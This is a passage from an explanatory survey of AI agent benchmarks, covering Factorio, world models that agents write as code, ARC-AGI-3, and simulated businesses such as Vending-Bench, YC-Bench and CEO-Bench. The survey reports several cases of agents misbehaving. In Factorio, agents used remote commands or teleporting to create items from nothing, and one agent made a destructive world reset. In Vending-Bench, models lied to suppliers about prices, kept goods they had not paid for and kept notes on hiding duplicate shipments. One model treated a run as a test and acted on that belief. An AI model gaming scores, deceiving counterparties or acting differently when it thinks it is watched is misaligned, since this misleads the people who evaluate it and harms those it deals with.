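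The quantities are right, but the plates have no way to reach the assembling machine. It stands well away from the furnaces, and the plates have been piling up in wooden chests. When the agent tries to run a belt across the gap, the belt has nowhere to start, because a chest occupies the tile in front of each furnace's inserter. The repair takes two more programs:

1. The agent takes 351 plates out of each chest, removes both chests and tries to lay the belt again. This fails too, because a third chest stands next to the assembling machine, on the tile where the belt has to end.
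2. The agent removes the third chest and repeats the commands that lay the belts. It also puts another 30 pieces of coal into the boiler. Plates now travel from the furnaces to the assembling machine, and the factory meets its quota.

The agent recovers here because it treats each failure as information about the map. It could have recovered faster with one query for everything in the belt's way, which would have found all three chests. Instead, it deals with the ones at the furnaces and then runs into the one at the other end. The program failed because the agent was wrong about which tiles were free, though the Python was valid and the quantities were fine.

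### Full chests and the 60-second check

The same chests show a weakness in the scoring. The two at the furnaces held 702 plates in total, enough for 351 gears, or about 22 minutes of production at the quota. If the agent had carried those plates to the chest beside the assembling machine and never built a belt, an inserter could have fed the machine from that chest, and the factory would have passed the 60-second check with no connection to the mine.

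The notes on version 0.3 call this buffering. Items in chests or on belts can satisfy a throughput check for a while even if the factory can't sustain the required rate. The ban on intervention keeps an agent from carrying plates to the machine during the measured minute, but the agent can still stock up beforehand, and a minute's quota of gears takes only 32 plates.

The team suggests a higher quota, which would make it impractical to supply a machine by hand. A longer check would also help, because an agent would need a larger stock to pass it, and the check would test the fuel supply too. In the gear-wheel example, the agent loads the boiler by hand and never builds a coal supply, so the "automatic" factory will stop when the coal runs out.

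### Results from the first half of 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the six models in the preprint, succeeding in 21.9% of its lab-play runs (21 of 96, with four runs for each of the 24 tasks). All of its successes came on seven tasks, where it succeeded about three times in four.

| Model | Successful lab-play runs | Programs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.9% | 50.6% |
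| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.1% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2% | 31.6% |

Half of Claude's programs failed, five times GPT-4o's failure rate, yet Claude built more working factories. About 43% of the lines in Claude's programs were print statements, which fits an agent that tries something and checks the result. GPT-4o printed much less and wrote many more assertions. A low error rate is weak evidence of ability in this environment, because an error uses one step and may give the agent information it needs.

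Many lab-play failures were spatial. Agents put machines too close together or on top of each other, left no room for connections and placed inserters wrongly. In the harder tasks, agents often made quick progress and then stalled or went backwards, because they broke a working part of the factory while trying to extend or repair it. When output was too low, they tended to check whether each machine was running rather than whether the machines were connected correctly. Even the best models struggled to coordinate more than six machines when a product had more than three ingredients.

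In open play, Claude's median production score over eight runs was 293,206, and it reached 28 milestones. Llama reached 26 milestones but scored only 54,998. Milestone counts distinguish these two models poorly, probably because one handmade item is enough to earn a milestone, while a high production score requires making items in large quantities.

Claude was also the only model that invested consistently in research. It began to use electric drills at around step 3,000, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Even so, it was far from finishing the game. Its final score equals the value of fewer than 100,000 pieces of iron ore, while Hopkins and colleagues estimate that a rocket launch takes about ten million raw resources.

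Other agents often chose short-sighted goals. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. Gemini and DeepSeek had both managed simple automation in lab-play, but they rarely attempted it in open-play, where they had no production target. Lab-play scores are therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave when it sets its own goals.

Some agents got stuck. GPT-4o called one method incorrectly for 78 steps in a row and received the same error message every time. In another run, GPT-4o mini failed to find any resources, decided something was wrong with the environment, and requested a reset 234 more times before the run ended.

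Two months later, the release notes for version 0.2, *Multi-Agent Factorio* (2025), described a system to help agents that were stuck with half-built factories. When a program ends in an error, the harness returns the game to its state before that program, and the agent rewrites the program until it runs without errors or the attempts run out. With this help, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lab-play score rose from 21.9% to 28.1%, close to the 29.1% that the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored without it.

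The gain may not come entirely from the cleaner factory. The system also removed failed attempts from the agent's history, which gave the model a shorter and less confusing record. Letting the agent undo mistakes also makes the test easier. This is reasonable if the real task allows it too, as software development often does, but a real factory can't return to its state before a bad decision.

### The models of September 2025

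For version 0.3, the team tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For the first time, models solved some of the harder half of the lab-play tasks, whose products can depend on more than a dozen ingredients. Open models had caught up with the best results from May and succeeded at making electronic circuits, steel, sulphur and plastic. The team also noted that the leading developers' models ranked in a similar order on GDPval, a test based on professional work.

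The size of the improvement is hard to quantify because the main results use pass@8, which counts a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, while the preprint's results are averages over all runs. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of at least one success in eight. The runs were also shorter than the preprint's, at 64 steps, and the harness compacted the history only when it neared the token limit. The successes on harder tasks are good evidence of progress, but comparing a pass@8 figure directly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.9% would exaggerate it.

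Average error rates ranged from 23% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 41% for Grok 4, with GPT-5 at 25% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 27%. The models differed more in the kinds of errors they made. Claude made no syntax errors, and the team classed 97.7% of its errors as pragmatic, meaning that the code was sound but didn't fit the state of the game. Syntax errors made up 21% of GPT-5's errors and 17% of Grok's, which is surprising for models that did well on coding tests. GPT-5 usually recovered from its errors, while Grok often repeated a failed fix.

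Many of the successes were only partly automatic. Agents met the quota by carrying materials between machines themselves or relying on full chests, without building the connections a larger factory would need. This is a sensible way to make 16 items a minute, but it doesn't scale, and it makes some passes on harder products weaker evidence of planning than they appear.

Most agents also defined few reusable functions. They could have written a function that builds a complete smelting line and called it whenever they needed another, much as Voyager's agent reused its Minecraft skills. Of the models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro commonly defined such functions. The others kept building one machine at a time with the basic methods, which takes more code and gives them more chances to misplace something.

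### What newer models have done

Nobody appears to have published lab-play scores for models released in 2026. The Factorio Learning Environment package has reached version 0.4.3, but its release page has no new benchmark results. The 2025 figures therefore describe only older models, and the evidence on what current agents can do in Factorio is limited to a few individual runs.

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 in the Factorio Learning Environment with a harness that gave it lasting memory and let it create subagents, which are further instances of the model with their own contexts. In seven days, the system researched 24 of 196 technologies and was 71% of the way through another, with no sign of stalling. It created 633 subagents, but no more than seven worked at once.

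The agent also made a serious mistake during the run, a destructive reset of the world that cut its completed technologies from five to one. It rebuilt and went on to complete 24, a far better outcome than GPT-4o mini's repeated appeals. Hopkins and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that agents occasionally triggered resets, and an interface that lets an agent erase its own factory remains a hazard in a week-long run.

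In a different run, an agent discovered that it could use the game's remote commands to create resources directly inside assembling machines. It did so despite regular messages meant to prevent cheating, and it saved the trick as a skill for later use. The preprint had reported no direct reward hacking but warned that its agents had been under little pressure to find any. A current production score therefore needs a check on where the items came from. In *claude plays factorio* (2026), a hobbyist's test outside this environment, Claude also teleported and created items from nothing when it had no instructions about fair play.

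The most impressive result used another Python interface to Factorio. *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* (Madden, 2026) reports that the model launched a rocket after 13.5 hours of game time, with the hostile creatures switched off. The interface enforced a human player's limits, such as how far the character can reach and how much of the map is visible. In Madden's earlier attempts, GPT-5.5 had failed to use conveyor belts at all.

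This single run doesn't show how often the model would succeed, but it does show that an agent can finish the game by writing programs, which was far beyond the models of early 2025. Late in the game, Sol still showed an old weakness: it failed to connect some of its production systems and made up for it by repeatedly carrying supplies between parts of the factory.

Agents can also sustain this way of working in other games. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that wrote 2,783 programs on the way to defeating the game's final dragon. *Factoriax* (2026) is a fast Factorio-style simulator for reinforcement learning, so it doesn't fill the gap in lab-play scores.

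### The missing human baseline and the text interface

Hopkins and colleagues published no human scores, but they showed that every lab-play task is solvable and that each step towards a rocket is achievable from the one before. The agents' failures therefore weren't caused by impossible tasks, unlike some failures on Apple's River Crossing puzzles. The researchers also report outperforming the agents in equivalent game time, but they knew the environment unusually well, and game time doesn't include the time a player stops to think.

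Without a human baseline, the scores can rank agents that used the same harness, but they can't measure how far an agent is from a competent person. The notes on version 0.3 call frontier models "shockingly bad" at Factorio "in human terms". That is probably fair if the 2025 models are compared with an experienced player using a screen and a mouse, but nobody knows how the same player would do with only Python methods and printed coordinates.

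This matters most for the claim that agents lack spatial reasoning. A person looking at the gear-wheel factory would immediately see the chest in the belt's path. The agent has to work out from coordinates that a chest at (15.5, 76.5) sits directly in front of an inserter at (15.5, 75.5). Some of its spatial mistakes may come from having only coordinates to work with, and many people would make the same mistakes under that condition.

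A later post on the same hobbyist's blog, *Claude Plays Factorio* (2026), provides a little evidence for this. It reports that adding each machine's pickup and drop-off points to the text Claude received made it easier for the model to judge whether things lined up. The resulting iron-plate factory almost worked. There was no controlled comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In 2025, version 0.2 could give agents a simplified, annotated image of the map. The team had the impression that this brought no significant improvement, and attributed that to weak vision models. Newer models may well benefit more from the images.

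The interface also does some of the spatial work for the agent. `nearest_buildable` finds a free area of a given size, and `connect_entities` routes a belt or pipe. A person at a screen has to do both by eye. Text access therefore makes some parts of the game harder and others easier, and the 2025 scores don't separate the two effects. A fair comparison with humans would need players who know the game, have had time to learn the Python methods, and work under the same limits as the agent.

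## Writing a program that simulates the environment and planning inside it

The agent in the gear-wheel factory kept running into chests because it acted on untested beliefs about the map. It could instead have written its beliefs about the environment as a program, called an *executable world model*, and tested its plan there. The program takes a state and an action and returns the next state, as the formula for Blocksworld does. PlanBench gives the rules in the problem file, but here the agent has to infer them from the results of its actions.

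The procedure usually goes like this:

1. The agent takes a few actions, and the harness records each transition: the observation before, the action, and the observation after.
2. The model proposes rules that would explain the record and writes them as code, including a guess about what counts as winning.
3. The harness replays the recorded actions through the program and compares every predicted observation with the real one.
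4. If any differ, the model repairs the program, and the harness replays the whole record again, in case the repair broke something that used to work.
5. Once the program reproduces the record, a search algorithm looks inside it for a sequence of actions that ends in a win.
6. The agent carries out the plan in the real environment and compares each result with the prediction.
7. When a prediction fails, the agent stops, adds the new transition to the record and goes back to step 4.

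Steps 2 to 4 are program synthesis, with the record as the specification, and step 5 is planning. The search takes little compute because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it only runs Python and makes no calls to the language model.

### Two rules that fit the same observations

Suppose an agent meets this game, in which P is the player, # is a wall and G is a green square of unknown purpose:

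```
. . . G
. . . .
P . # .
```

The agent presses RIGHT, and the player moves one cell. It presses RIGHT again, and nothing happens. Two different programs reproduce this record, if the edges of the grid also block movement:

```python
def step(cell, move):     # move one cell
    new = neighbour(cell, move)
    return cell if blocked(new) else new

def slide(cell, move):    # keep moving until blocked
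    while not blocked(neighbour(cell, move)):
        cell = neighbour(cell, move)
    return cell
```

LEFT and DOWN would be wasted actions, since both programs predict the same result for them. UP separates the two:

| Action | `step` predicts | `slide` predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGHT | One cell right | One cell right | One cell right |
| RIGHT | No movement | No movement | No movement |
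| UP | Middle row | Top row | Top row |

The agent can drop `step`. If the green square is the goal, the test also took no extra moves, because the shortest plan starts with UP under both `step` (UP, UP, RIGHT, RIGHT) and `slide` (UP, RIGHT).

The three observations still don't prove `slide`, because they also fit a rule that moves the player two cells vertically and one cell horizontally. Only the next RIGHT will distinguish the two rules. The guess that the green square is the goal is also untested.

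### WorldCoder and programs that play board games

WorldCoder (Tang et al., 2024) was an early language-model agent of this kind. It wrote Python functions for transitions and rewards, used them to plan, and acted. When the functions made wrong predictions, it showed these to the language model, which corrected the code. It also preferred programs in which the planner could find a reward, especially when it was unsure where the rewards were (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In the grid game, it would favour "the green square wins" over "nothing here wins", because the first guess gives the agent something to try, and the agent then either wins or learns that the guess was wrong.

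In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024) worked from recorded play instead of live interaction. They used tree search to write the program itself, choosing which draft to extend, improve or debug.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Google DeepMind, 2025) applies the idea to board and card games. The language model translates the written rules and some sample games into Python functions that compute the next state, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these functions to simulate many continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and chooses the moves. The language model also writes functions that estimate how good a position is, which makes the search more efficient.

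*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the approach on two familiar games. Once the generated programs predicted every test transition correctly, searching with the program beat the same language model choosing its own moves by 29 games to 1 at Connect Four. This result strongly supports adding search, but it is weak evidence that models can infer unfamiliar rules, because the model was given the rules and Connect Four was surely in its training data. All the model calls in the study cost about $2.

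### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 removes both kinds of help. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, released it in March 2026 as a collection of original puzzle games. At each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of the available actions. The game doesn't explain what the actions do, which shapes are objects or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels that share rules and generally get harder, so what the player learns early is useful later. The games contain no randomness.

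The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions the agent needs. If first-time human players typically need h actions for a level and the agent completes it in a actions, the level earns

e = min(115, 100 × (h/a)²).

An unfinished level earns nothing. The game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Suppose that in a three-level game an agent finishes level 1 in 40 actions, where people take 20, finishes level 2 in 30 actions, the same as people, and never finishes level 3. The levels earn 25, 100 and 0, so the game score is (1 × 25 + 2 × 100 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 37.5. The score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 50, so very efficient play on early levels can't make up for unfinished later ones.

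This formula does not penalise thinking, writing code or making simulated moves, so it favours agents that work out a plan in a simulator over agents that explore by trial and error, however much computing the planning takes.

At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI.

### Tycho and Retrodict

By July, several teams had built harnesses that scored close to 100% on the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho at 100.0% for $2,986 and Retrodict at 99.9% for $654.

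*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a harness in which the agent can write a Python program with four required functions. These set up a level from its first frame, apply an action, draw the resulting grid, and report whether the player has won, lost or neither. The agent that plays the game, called the actor, can hand the program to a builder, a subagent that repairs it and returns advice or a plan. Only the actor can make real moves, and it may ignore the program.

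In a game called ka59, the player must move pieces into sockets past pistons that push things. In the agent's program, all pistons extended downwards, and a search of all 6,888 reachable states found no way to win. The agent took this as a sign that a rule was wrong. It guessed that each piston extends away from the surface that holds it, and found a plan whose first action would test the guess. That action had the predicted result, and the agent finished the level in 45 actions, against a human baseline of 132.

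In another game, tu93, the program predicted that the player could safely enter a patrol's cell because the patrol would move away. The move was safe, but only because the contact blew up the patrol. The builder added the explosion rule, checked that the program now reproduced all 168 recorded transitions that counted towards the test, and found a 12-action route to the goal that used the new rule.

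Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of managing the program, using Claude Opus 4.8:

| Who maintained the program | Score | Correct predictions of the next frame |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no program) | 79.07 | None made |
| The actor | 85.36 | 13.9% |
| A builder, when the actor asked | 88.49 | 16.2% |
| A builder, automatically after failed checks | 83.07 | 88.1% |

The most accurate programs didn't produce the best play. However, each method was run only once, and the differences among the three methods that used a program could easily be due to the choice of games. In another game, sk48, an accurate program didn't help because the agent didn't know the goal. Its simulator reproduced the movements it had seen, but a replay test provides little evidence about the goal until the record contains a win. The agent guessed one goal after another, found a plan for each, and took 314 actions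 without completing a level.

The table also includes a version of Tycho without an executable world model, which scored 79.07. The same Claude model scored 4.79 on these games in ARC Prize's standard harness. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that most of Tycho's gain came from its other features, such as an exact record of past frames that the agent could query with Python.

Retrodict, by Ryan Brown, requires a proposed rule to pass the replay test before the agent acts on it in the real environment. It logs every frame, and the rule must "retrodict", or account for, that history. Retrodict's listed run took 7,703 actions, 16% more than Tycho's 6,641, but cost less than a quarter as much.

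### What current models do without a special harness

ARC Prize's own tests use hidden games and two general-purpose harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. Neither one supplies a simulator or a planner. Lehmann and colleagues collected the verified scores up to 22 November 2026, some of which appear here:

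| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.52% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 97.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100.0% |

Memory makes a large difference here. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's improved results to keeping its reasoning and turning on compaction.

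Current models may still use world models that they build themselves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

In November, Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with newer models, and every method averaged at least 98.68 on the public games. For GPT-6.2 Sol, maintaining a program cut the number of actions by about 4% and raised the average cost of a run from $26 to $35. One of those runs scored 100 for about $31, roughly a hundredth of the price of Tycho's July run. The two Claude models almost never used the program unless the harness started the builder automatically. Starting it automatically saved 6% to 14% of actions compared with direct reasoning, but cost about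 three times as much. Even the agents without a formal world model could use Python, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of having code at all.

### Public games and hidden games

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's view that public scores aren't a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune a system to games they can see. Lehmann and colleagues developed Tycho on five of the public games. The models in their November study were released after all 25 were public, so those games may have been in the models' training data.

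Agents can also get help from earlier runs. Bedi (2026) reports in *arc agi arcade* that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public games by learning from manuals that a GPT-5.6 agent had written. Because Gemini had these manuals, its score reflects knowledge passed on from another agent and does not measure how well it works out an unfamiliar game.

Public scores are mostly self-reported, and their rules vary. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used another model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which can only raise the score. They also note that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on public games but a verified 7.78% on semi-private ones. The public games may be easier, but whatever the reason for the gap, a public score is a poor estimate of the score on hidden games.

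GPT-6.2 Astra's 100.0% score is much better evidence that agents can learn unfamiliar games of this type. It doesn't show that Tycho's or Retrodict's method would help on hidden games, because their perfect and near-perfect scores come from the public set.

Smaller systems are further behind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Entries in that competition have to run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open model and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Its agents test ideas with short batches of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. This is much the same procedure, but it doesn't require a complete simulator.

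### Random, hidden and unwritable rules

ARC-AGI-3 suits executable world models unusually well. Its rules are exact, and people can work them out in a reasonable number of moves.

Randomness weakens the replay test, because one failed prediction no longer refutes a rule. Suppose a door opens on 8 of 10 attempts. A program that gives the door an 80% chance of opening makes that record about seven times as likely as one that gives it 50%, since 0.8⁸ × 0.2² / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9. The agent should lean towards 80%, but it needs more attempts to be confident, and each one may take considerable time or resources. Some researchers, including Curtis and colleagues (cited in *Code World Model*, 2026), have had models write programs that include probabilities. The planner then has to look for a plan that works well on average rather than one that is certain to succeed.

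Hidden facts make planning harder even when nothing is random. In tu93, a bar of 64 cells shows how much of the move budget remains, but not the budget itself. After one move, the bar has 63 cells, which fits any budget from 43 to 127 moves. After the second, it has 61, which narrows the range to 43 to 51. The actual budget is 50. A plan of 48 moves would be safe under some of these budgets and fatal under others. The program therefore has to remember which possibilities earlier turns left open, because the current frame doesn't contain enough information.

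Card games pose the same problem because the player can't see an opponent's hand. For these games, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) requires an extra function that generates complete game histories consistent with what the player has seen. The planner can then search many possible deals instead of assuming one. This works if the program describes all the possibilities, which is realistic for a pack of cards but much less so for a competitor's business plans.

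When there are too many rules to write down, a partial model may be enough. On another level of tu93, Tycho's program reduced the screen to a 9 × 13 map of rooms and did not predict how the move counter would look. The search found a working 13-action plan after examining only 189 states. But the agent may leave out something that matters, such as the patrol's explosion, and find out only when the plan fails.

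A language model can also predict outcomes directly, without writing a program. This suits outcomes that are hard to state as rules, such as a customer's reaction to a higher price, but it requires a model call for every simulated step. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that code gives exactly reproducible transitions that a separate program can check. A shop agent might reasonably use code to simulate its cash and stock, and a language model to predict how its customers will behave.

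## Simulated businesses and games in which early choices pay off late

Several tests have agents run a simulated business for a year or longer of simulated time. An agent may wait weeks to learn whether a price rise was a mistake, and will have made many other decisions by then, whereas a player in ARC-AGI-3 sees the effect of each move in the next frame. The agent also can't see everything that affects the business, and its gains and losses compound. The score is usually the cash left at the end.

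### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, a company that studies how well agents run businesses, released Vending-Bench in February 2025 and has since replaced it with a harder version. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year. Its work follows a loop:

1. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates by email and places an order.
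2. The goods arrive at a storage site. The agent moves them into the machine and sets prices.
3. Customers buy more or less depending on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the account automatically, but the agent has to collect the cash.
4. New email arrives overnight, and the agent starts the next day.

The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent misses the payment more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance after a year, so unsold stock doesn't count. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

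Each of these jobs is easy, but early agents couldn't keep doing them. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into "meltdown" loops, long digressions from which they rarely recovered. Some of these loops involved conspiracy theories, according to The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts*. The failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits weren't the cause. This rules out only the simplest memory problem, a full context window, because a model can also overlook an order that is still in its context.

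In the second version, suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. These are some recent averages, usually over five or six runs and rounded to the nearest $100:

| Model | Balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
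| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Andon Labs finds that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy their stock at low prices. Among the leading models, the test now seems to measure bargaining at least as much as staying on task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times the best model's balance. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than measuring it by having a person take the test.

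Claude Fable 5.2 scored surprisingly poorly for a model that did so well on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account of Andon Labs' findings, reports that the model identified the run as a test and recalled details of the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a likely trap and customers' complaints as likely test questions. Its orders were too small for wholesale prices, and it paid 40% more for the same goods because it bargained weakly. Andon Labs thought that caution explained only part of the low score. Still, the score partly reflects the model's assumptions about the test, which is a risk for any benchmark with a published description.

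Some of the profit also came from lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to negotiate it down to $1.00. It told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Money gained in these ways counts toward the final balance like any other. But GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the three and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so a high score doesn't require deception.

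### How a profitable month can bankrupt a firm

Many mistakes in running a vending machine show up quickly. If the price is too high, for example, sales drop the next day. Mistakes are more dangerous when their effects take longer to appear.

A firm has $5,000 in cash and 100 subscribers who each pay $100 a month. Rent and wages cost $7,000 a month, and customer support costs another $2,000. Subscribers all stay if the firm provides support, but a fifth of them leave at the end of every month if it doesn't. The firm cannot find new subscribers.

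| Month | Cash with support | Subscribers without support | Cash without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | 100 | $8,000 |
| 2 | $7,000 | 80 | $9,000 |
| 3 | $8,000 | 64 | $8,400 |
| 4 | $9,000 | 51 | $6,500 |
| 5 | $10,000 | 41 | $3,600 |
| 6 | $11,000 | 33 | –$100 |

Cutting support is the best choice this month and still looks better after three months, but the firm is bankrupt by the sixth. Without support, revenue in month n is about 10,000 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ dollars, so total revenue can never exceed 10,000 / (1 − 0.8) = $50,000. The other costs add $7,000 every month.

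A receding-horizon planner that compares cash balances would have to look at least four months ahead to choose correctly. Waiting until cash falls is also too late. Cash first falls in month 3, and if the agent restores support in month 4, its 51 subscribers bring in $5,100 against costs of $9,000, and the firm still goes bankrupt in month 6. Subscriber numbers had already fallen in month 2, while cash was still rising, so a good agent would watch the figures that predict cash as well as cash itself.

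### YC-Bench: trust, payroll and bad clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on choices whose effects come late. The agent runs a startup for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees, whom it can't replace. It accepts tasks from six clients, assigns employees to them and advances the clock to the next event. Each completed task has two effects that compound. It raises the pay of everyone who worked on it, so the payroll never shrinks, and it builds trust with the client. At full trust, that client's tasks take half as much work. Because work for one client slightly reduces trust with the others, the agent benefits from choosing a few clients early and staying with them.

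About a third of the clients are dishonest. When the agent accepts one of their tasks, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount, and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. Their tasks pay well, so the agent can identify these clients only by noticing that it keeps failing their tasks. Each missed deadline costs the firm 35% of the advertised payment and lowers its reputation. The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of history and a page of the agent's notes. An agent that doesn't write down a bad client's name may well accept that client again, although it can also look up its past successes and failures with each client.

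The team ran each of 12 models on three seeds, which are numbers that fix the simulation's random choices. Only three models consistently finished above the $200,000 they started with: Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 just over $1 million. Two others made a profit on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. GLM-5 finished with nearly as much as Opus, but cost about $8 per run in model fees, compared with $86 for Opus.

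The clearest failure was accepting too many tasks at once. An employee who works on several tasks splits their time among them. Suppose the whole staff can finish a task in five days, and each task has a seven-day deadline that starts when the agent accepts it. If the agent accepts each task only after finishing the previous one, four tasks take 20 days and all are on time. If it accepts all four on the first day and divides the staff equally, none is ready before day 20, and all four are late. At $10,000 a task, the first method earns $40,000 and the second costs $14,000 in penalties.

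In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for checking deadlines and a rule to do one task at a time, but on the next turn it accepted four tasks without inspecting them. It averaged seven tasks at once over that run, with a peak of 16. Its average final balance across the three seeds was $103,000. The system prompt was partly responsible, because it told agents to run several tasks at once when possible, but Opus averaged two with the same prompt.

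Other models made different mistakes. Grok 4.20 correctly noted that it was running out of money, then accepted a task from a client it had never satisfied. Gemini 3 Flash hardly reflected. It repeated the same four commands every turn, put all eight employees on each task and failed all 12 tasks it accepted from dishonest clients. It still averaged $394,000, nearly four times as much as Sonnet, and never went bankrupt, because it completed enough other tasks to cover the losses.

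He et al. call note-taking the strongest predictor of success. The best models wrote many notes, but Sonnet wrote them more often than GLM-5 and earned less than a tenth as much. Notes help only if the agent acts on them, and even Opus once failed to do so, accepting a task in August from a client on its own blacklist.

He and colleagues also wrote a greedy baseline, a short script that takes the best-paid task on offer and assigns everyone to it. Half of the models accepted tasks from dishonest clients more often than chance would predict.

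### CEO-Bench: losing money first

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the most elaborate of these simulations, has the agent run a software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the run ends if its cash falls below zero. As in Factorio, the agent acts by writing Python. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large customers and query a database of 19 tables. It can't see how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to estimate both from cancellations, support requests and simulated social media. Meanwhile, competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

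The software company has to spend money long before it sees most of the benefits. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 let its cash fall from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 while it paid for advertising, development and computing capacity. It finished with $12.6 million. On Vending-Bench 2, the same model's average balance rose fairly steadily from $500 to about $5,700 once it had found good suppliers and products. An agent that refuses to lose money in any month can therefore do reasonably well with a vending machine but will never build the software company. Claude Opus 4.7 came close to that policy, cutting spending early to protect its cash, and its best run ended with $70,620.

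| Agent | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 |
| Scripted baseline | $15.76 million | – |

Of the 16 models, only the first three in the table finished any run with more than they started with, and four went bankrupt every time. One of those four was Gemini 3 Flash, which had survived every run of YC-Bench with a fixed routine. These results predate GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, so current models may well do better.

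The best agents wrote small world models of the company. Late in its best run, Fable 5 had a script that projected its cash to the end of the simulation under several assumptions about customer renewals. Chen and colleagues also asked every agent each week to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the models that always went bankrupt. This fits the idea that agents fail because they misjudge delayed effects. But this compares very strong agents with very weak ones, which differ in many other ways, including how often they use the word "if" in their notes.

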